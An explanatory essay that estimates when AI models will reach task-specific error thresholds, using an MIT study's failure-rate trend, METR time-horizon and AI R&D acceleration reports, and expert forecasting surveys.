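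Developers have other ways to improve models. Reinforcement learning produces its own training material, and better methods get more out of the same computing power. AI systems can also help find those methods. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to measure this effect. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that models there were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. They estimated that about 80% of the speed-up could come from using AI in research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

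If AI keeps speeding up AI research, the faster progress could make up for a shortage of money or training text. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates to superintelligence within a year by assuming that each speed-up produces the next, though she calls this extrapolation naive.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Zvi adds that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part that bears most directly on whether progress can continue. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.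 If they are right, progress should slow when spending grows less quickly, though it may not if METR is right.

A slowdown would mainly weaken the case that models will become good enough soon. They could still reach a threshold only slightly above their present ability, and they could keep improving slowly after spending levelled off.

### Adoption and reliability

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change work over decades. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products, and people adopting those products, each of which has its own delays. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit the motors.

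There are signs of such a delay. In a 2026 passage that Willison quotes, Evans writes that a chatbot hasn't changed people's lives if they use it only a couple of times a week. OpenAI blames this light use on a "capability gap" between what models can do and what people do with them, while Evans suspects that the product doesn't yet meet a clear need. OpenAI's researchers have adopted agents much faster. The median researcher's use in October 2026 was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. But these researchers build the agents and don't pay for them.

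Slow adoption doesn't show that a model can't do a task. An editor could take years to start using a model that passes her test. Poor reliability does count against a model, because one that fails too often isn't good enough, however impressive its best work is. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. A trend in scores from a developer's tests could be misleading in the same way.

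### When a rising curve stops short

Suppose all the objections so far only delay progress. Models could still keep improving and never become good enough. In the table, one model line would eventually get every contract right, and the other can never get more than 80% right. Both follow the usual S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then fast, then slow again:

| Year | Limit of 100% | Limit of 80% |
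| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 48% |
| 5 | 80% | 70% |
| 7 | 94% | 77% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |

The editor's threshold was an error rate of 7%, so she needs a model that is right more than 93% of the time. The first line passes 93% in year 7 and the second never does. In year 3 they are only 2 points apart, and a test with 200 contracts can't reliably separate them because its margin of error is about 7 points either way. Anyone who extends the curve then is guessing where it will end, however fast it has risen so far.

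Missing information could limit how well a model does a task. Suppose authors change 10% of the editor's contracts by email after sending them, and the model sees only the original file. It will get those 10% wrong however capable it becomes, so it will fail her test. If the lawyer normally rings the author and hears about the change, handing the work to the model won't be worthwhile until someone gives it the emails or lets it ask the author.

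But suppose the lawyer never hears about the emails either. He gets the same 10% wrong, plus 2% of the others, or 11.8% in total. Under the cost rule, the threshold rises to 16.8%, and a model passes if it gets fewer than about 7.6% of the unchanged contracts wrong. A limit that applies equally to people doesn't stop a model from becoming good enough, because the threshold depends on how well people do.

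Much of the uncertainty in forecasting affects people and models alike. Nobody can know which way a close election will go, so neither the bots nor Metaculus's professionals can approach a perfect score, and the bots still nearly caught up with the professionals. Unwritten knowledge is different because people have it and the model doesn't. To judge whether progress will be enough for a particular task, someone should therefore look for things that the people doing it now can find out and the model can't.

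## Estimating when a model will be good enough

If nothing stops a model from reaching the threshold, people can estimate when it will get there from its current error rate, how fast that rate is falling, and the highest error rate they can accept. The choice of acceptable error rate can move the date as much as the pace of progress does, though most arguments about dates are about the pace.

### From a trend to a date

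The MIT study of text tasks suits this calculation because its raters judged many kinds of ordinary work. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

Going from 30% failures to 10% takes about 1.6 halvings, since log₂(30/10) is about 1.6. At the study's pace that is 3.5 to 4.4 years, so models would get there around 2029 or 2030. Reaching 1% takes 4.9 halvings, or 11 to 14 years. All the dates in this table are arithmetic on the study's trend, not forecasts by Mertens and colleagues:

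| Highest acceptable failure rate | Date if failures keep halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years | Date on the study's fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2029–2030 | 2028 |
| 7% (the editor's contracts) | 2030–2031 | 2029 |
| 5% | 2031–2032 | 2030 |
| 1% | 2036–2039 | 2034 |
| 0.1% | 2043–2048 | 2040 |

The last column uses a formula that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the leading models' results:

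log-odds of success = 0.44 − 0.31 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.41 × (years since January 2023)

On this curve, the odds of success grow about 1.5-fold every year, but the time the failure rate takes to halve isn't constant. Mertens and colleagues measured it around December 2024, when the models still failed on about a third of the tasks. Once failures are rare, the failure rate on the same curve halves every 1.7 years, which is why the dates in the last column are earlier.

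No model in the study came close to a 1% failure rate, so the data can't show which column is right at that level. Mertens and colleagues warn that a different type of curve could give substantially different dates for high success rates. The choice of curve alone makes the date uncertain by about two years for someone who can accept 10% failures, and by about five years for someone who needs 1%.

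The date also depends on what counts as a success. These figures use the study's lowest pass mark, an answer that a manager could use without edits. Requiring answers at least as good as an average worker's delays each date by about a year, and requiring answers better than an average worker's delays it by nearly three and a half years. Both delays assume that the odds of success grow 1.5-fold a year on every mark, which is reasonable because newer models improved by similar amounts on all three.

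### Why fast doubling doesn't mean a near threshold

Mertens and colleagues calculate from the same data that the length of the tasks models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is near the fast end of METR's estimates, most of which are between about two and seven months. Such fast growth seems hard to reconcile with models not reaching a 1% failure rate until the 2030s.

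The two results are consistent because length hardly affects success in this study. Doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success by only about 9%. A 1.5-fold yearly gain in the odds therefore offsets more than four doublings, or one every 2.7 months. In that time, the success rate on a 90-minute task rises only from 70% to just under 72%. Over a year, it rises to 78%, while the length of task that models complete at a given success rate grows about 22-fold.

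Length matters much more in METR's software tasks. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated METR's curve and found it about three and a half times as steep as their own. With a curve that steep, the same yearly gain in the odds would double the task length only every nine and a half months.

The flat curve also produces absurd horizons. By the formula, the leading models of late 2025 had a 50% horizon of about 35 working weeks and a 90% horizon of less than a second. Both figures lie far outside the range of tasks in the study, so neither describes what the models could do. But the gap between them shows why a firm that needs 90% success shouldn't rely on a long 50% horizon. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, which is also what a user needs to know.

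METR's doublings aren't all equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a trend from the easier range into the harder one will expect progress too soon. However, METR's estimate of the 80% horizon rose within the harder range, from about half an hour for Claude Opus 4.5 to about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

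### The study's own projection

Mertens and colleagues used more than 60,000 ratings to project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, with near-perfect results several years later. An earlier version of the study, from spring 2026, used about 17,000 ratings and projected 80% to 95% by 2029.

The new projection sounds more optimistic mostly because of the extra year. If the odds of success grow 1.5-fold, a success rate of 80% becomes 86%, and 95% becomes 97%. The estimated time for failures to halve fell slightly, from 2.4 to 3.2 years to 2.2 to 2.8 years. The doubling time for task length fell much more, from 3.8 months to 2.7, partly because the new data showed an even weaker effect of length.

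Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, and they give several reasons why it might slow. The computing power behind leading models has already grown by several orders of magnitude, and further growth may become too expensive. Better training methods may be arriving more slowly, and chips may be running into physical limits. These are good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the projection is an upper bound only if progress doesn't speed up.

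### Whether the 2026 models fit the trend

The study includes no model released after August 2025. If the trend had continued, the leading models of November 2026 would succeed on about 81% of 90-minute tasks. Testing this would be fairly simple, since the tasks and the rating scale already exist.

Other tests suggest faster progress. OpenAI estimates that its agents' odds of success on research tasks of two to four hours almost tripled between March and October 2026, while the MIT trend would have given a 1.3-fold rise. The best scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also rose much faster than the MIT trend, though better software and more time explain part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index.

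This is weak evidence that the trend has changed for ordinary text work. OpenAI's agents run experiments and correct their own code, whereas the models in the MIT study wrote one answer of up to 700 words. An agent that can test its work may improve quickly on research tasks without getting much better at writing a letter to an angry customer. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, wasn't surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America.

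### What forecasters mean by their dates

Forecasts of when AI will match people range from the next year or two to the next century. Much of that range comes from different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the same panel answered an easier and a harder question:

| Forecast | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
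| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% success on software tasks of at least 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The institute defines AGI very strictly. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. Changing the definition moves the experts' date by 20 years, but asking superforecasters instead of experts moves it by only two or three.

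The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gives that an 80% chance and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey by the group AI Impacts, shows an even larger effect of wording. AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when people could build machines that do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation.

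Those two dates hardly make sense together, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap must come largely from how people respond to the questions. Perhaps they imagine a benchmark when they read "task" and a nurse when they read "occupation". The predicted date for machines doing every task also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the 2023 answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

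Even on a clearly defined question, the institute's panel may have been too cautious. Its experts' median prediction for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. At METR's pace of one doubling every four months, the longest 80% horizon would have reached 8 hours in autumn 2026, more than three years before the experts' median date. The experts may have expected progress to slow, but many had probably just not caught up with the latest models.

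Some forecasters disagree about more than definitions. Daniel Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. If it happened, AI would probably meet even the institute's strict definition within a few years, so he and the median expert expect different things. They disagree partly about how much AI will speed up its own development.

The editor needs a model that gets fewer than 7% of contract summaries seriously wrong, and none of these definitions describes that threshold. A model could meet it decades before one outperforms the best nurses, architects and judges at their desk work. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can therefore, without contradiction, expect her to hand the summaries over to a model in 2028.

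### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The main evidence for a faster trend is METR's report of 5 November 2026, in which METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, METR also thought that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

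Some of the evidence comes from three models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi concedes that one can argue from public models alone that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos, but he thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included. The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. By Zvi's account, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

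Anthropic defined a danger line for itself, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said its models had not reached that line. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra thought the models had reached it.

Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Suppose the leading company gains 15 points a year on some index, and a rival that starts 10 points behind draws level after a year. The rival has gained 25 points, about 1.7 times the leader's gain, even though the leader hasn't sped up. This explanation would be strong if Anthropic had only just drawn level, but it is weaker if, as Rodriguez says, Anthropic's internal models are better than any the public has seen. Competitors may also have unreleased models that are better than the public ones.

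Higher spending, the explanation Naam takes from Imas and Garicano, could also account for much of it. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because companies also spend on staff, data and computing power for experiments. Imas and Garicano's analysis doesn't show how much AI contributed, and outsiders can't work that out from METR's redacted report.

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR collected these answers through informal polls and interviews. They deserve little weight, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

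A large gain for individuals can still mean only a twofold gain for the company. Suppose half of the time in a research project is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. The whole project would be only about 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI could at most double its speed. METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but this is one of the findings that outsiders can't check.

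AI did less well on a more open test. In July 2026, METR compared what people and agents can achieve for the same money on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 82 improvements had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of work on each further 1% of speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

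Six models then tried to beat a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. It was between $0 and $3,300 for the six models, and above it people achieved more for the same money.

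This test is closer to AI research than an exam is, and anyone can check whether a change makes training faster. But it is only one task, people had already found the easier improvements, and METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. The agents were also weaker than Anthropic's internal models. The results are good reason to doubt that AI was doing most of the creative work in mid-2026, but they don't rule out a twofold speed-up that comes mainly from faster coding and experiments.

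OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of building an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. A company's target for its own product is weak evidence of when the company will succeed.

### How much the dispute changes the date

The dispute matters most to people with strict pass marks. This table starts from a 30% failure rate in the third quarter of 2025 and uses the MIT study's fitted curve, with the odds of success growing at half the study's pace, at the same pace and at twice the pace:

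| Highest acceptable failure rate | Half the pace | Same pace | Twice the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2032 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 7% | 2034 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 5% | 2035 | 2030 | 2028 |
| 1% | 2043 | 2034 | 2030 |

Rodriguez notes that METR's estimate concerns tasks that are easy to measure, and nobody knows how much of the gain carries over to judgement tasks. METR's report therefore doesn't imply the dates in the last column for contracts or customer letters. The column also leaves out the possibility that each speed-up leads to another, which would make all its dates too late. For a task where the model lacks information that people have, every date in the table could be too early.

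Naam's estimates suggest how much to allow for messy real work. He calculates that the AI Futures Project's original 2025 scenario overstates by more than 100-fold the length of real research tasks that AI can do. That is about seven doublings, so if real performance doubled every four months, it would reach the scenario's level a little over two years late. If it doubled once a year, it would be about seven years late. His evidence that the gap is growing therefore affects the estimated date more than the current size of the gap does.

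### Forecasting or testing again

The editor could try to estimate a date from her own tests. Suppose a model makes serious errors in summarizing 13 of her 66 contracts, and a year later a new version makes them in 9 of the same 13 and no others. If the odds of a correct summary kept growing at that rate, a model would reach her 7% threshold about 20 months after the second test. But if a version that was no better overall changed four results, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight, so she can't be confident that the improvement is a trend.

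Testing again is cheaper for her than forecasting precisely. Repeating her test costs about $2,400, while handing the work to a model a year earlier saves about $28,400. If she would otherwise wait another year, a test is worth paying for once a new version has more than about an 8% chance of passing. She shouldn't test every minor update, because each test gives a model that isn't good enough another chance to pass by luck.

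People who have to commit years ahead can't wait for a test result. A student who starts a three-year law degree in 2027 will graduate in 2030. By then, models will meet a 5% pass mark on text tasks if progress continues at the MIT study's pace, but not if that pace halves. They will only just meet a 1% mark by then even if the pace doubles. Before relying on these estimates, the student would need to know how many errors future clients will accept, and how much of a lawyer's work consists of tasks like those in the study.
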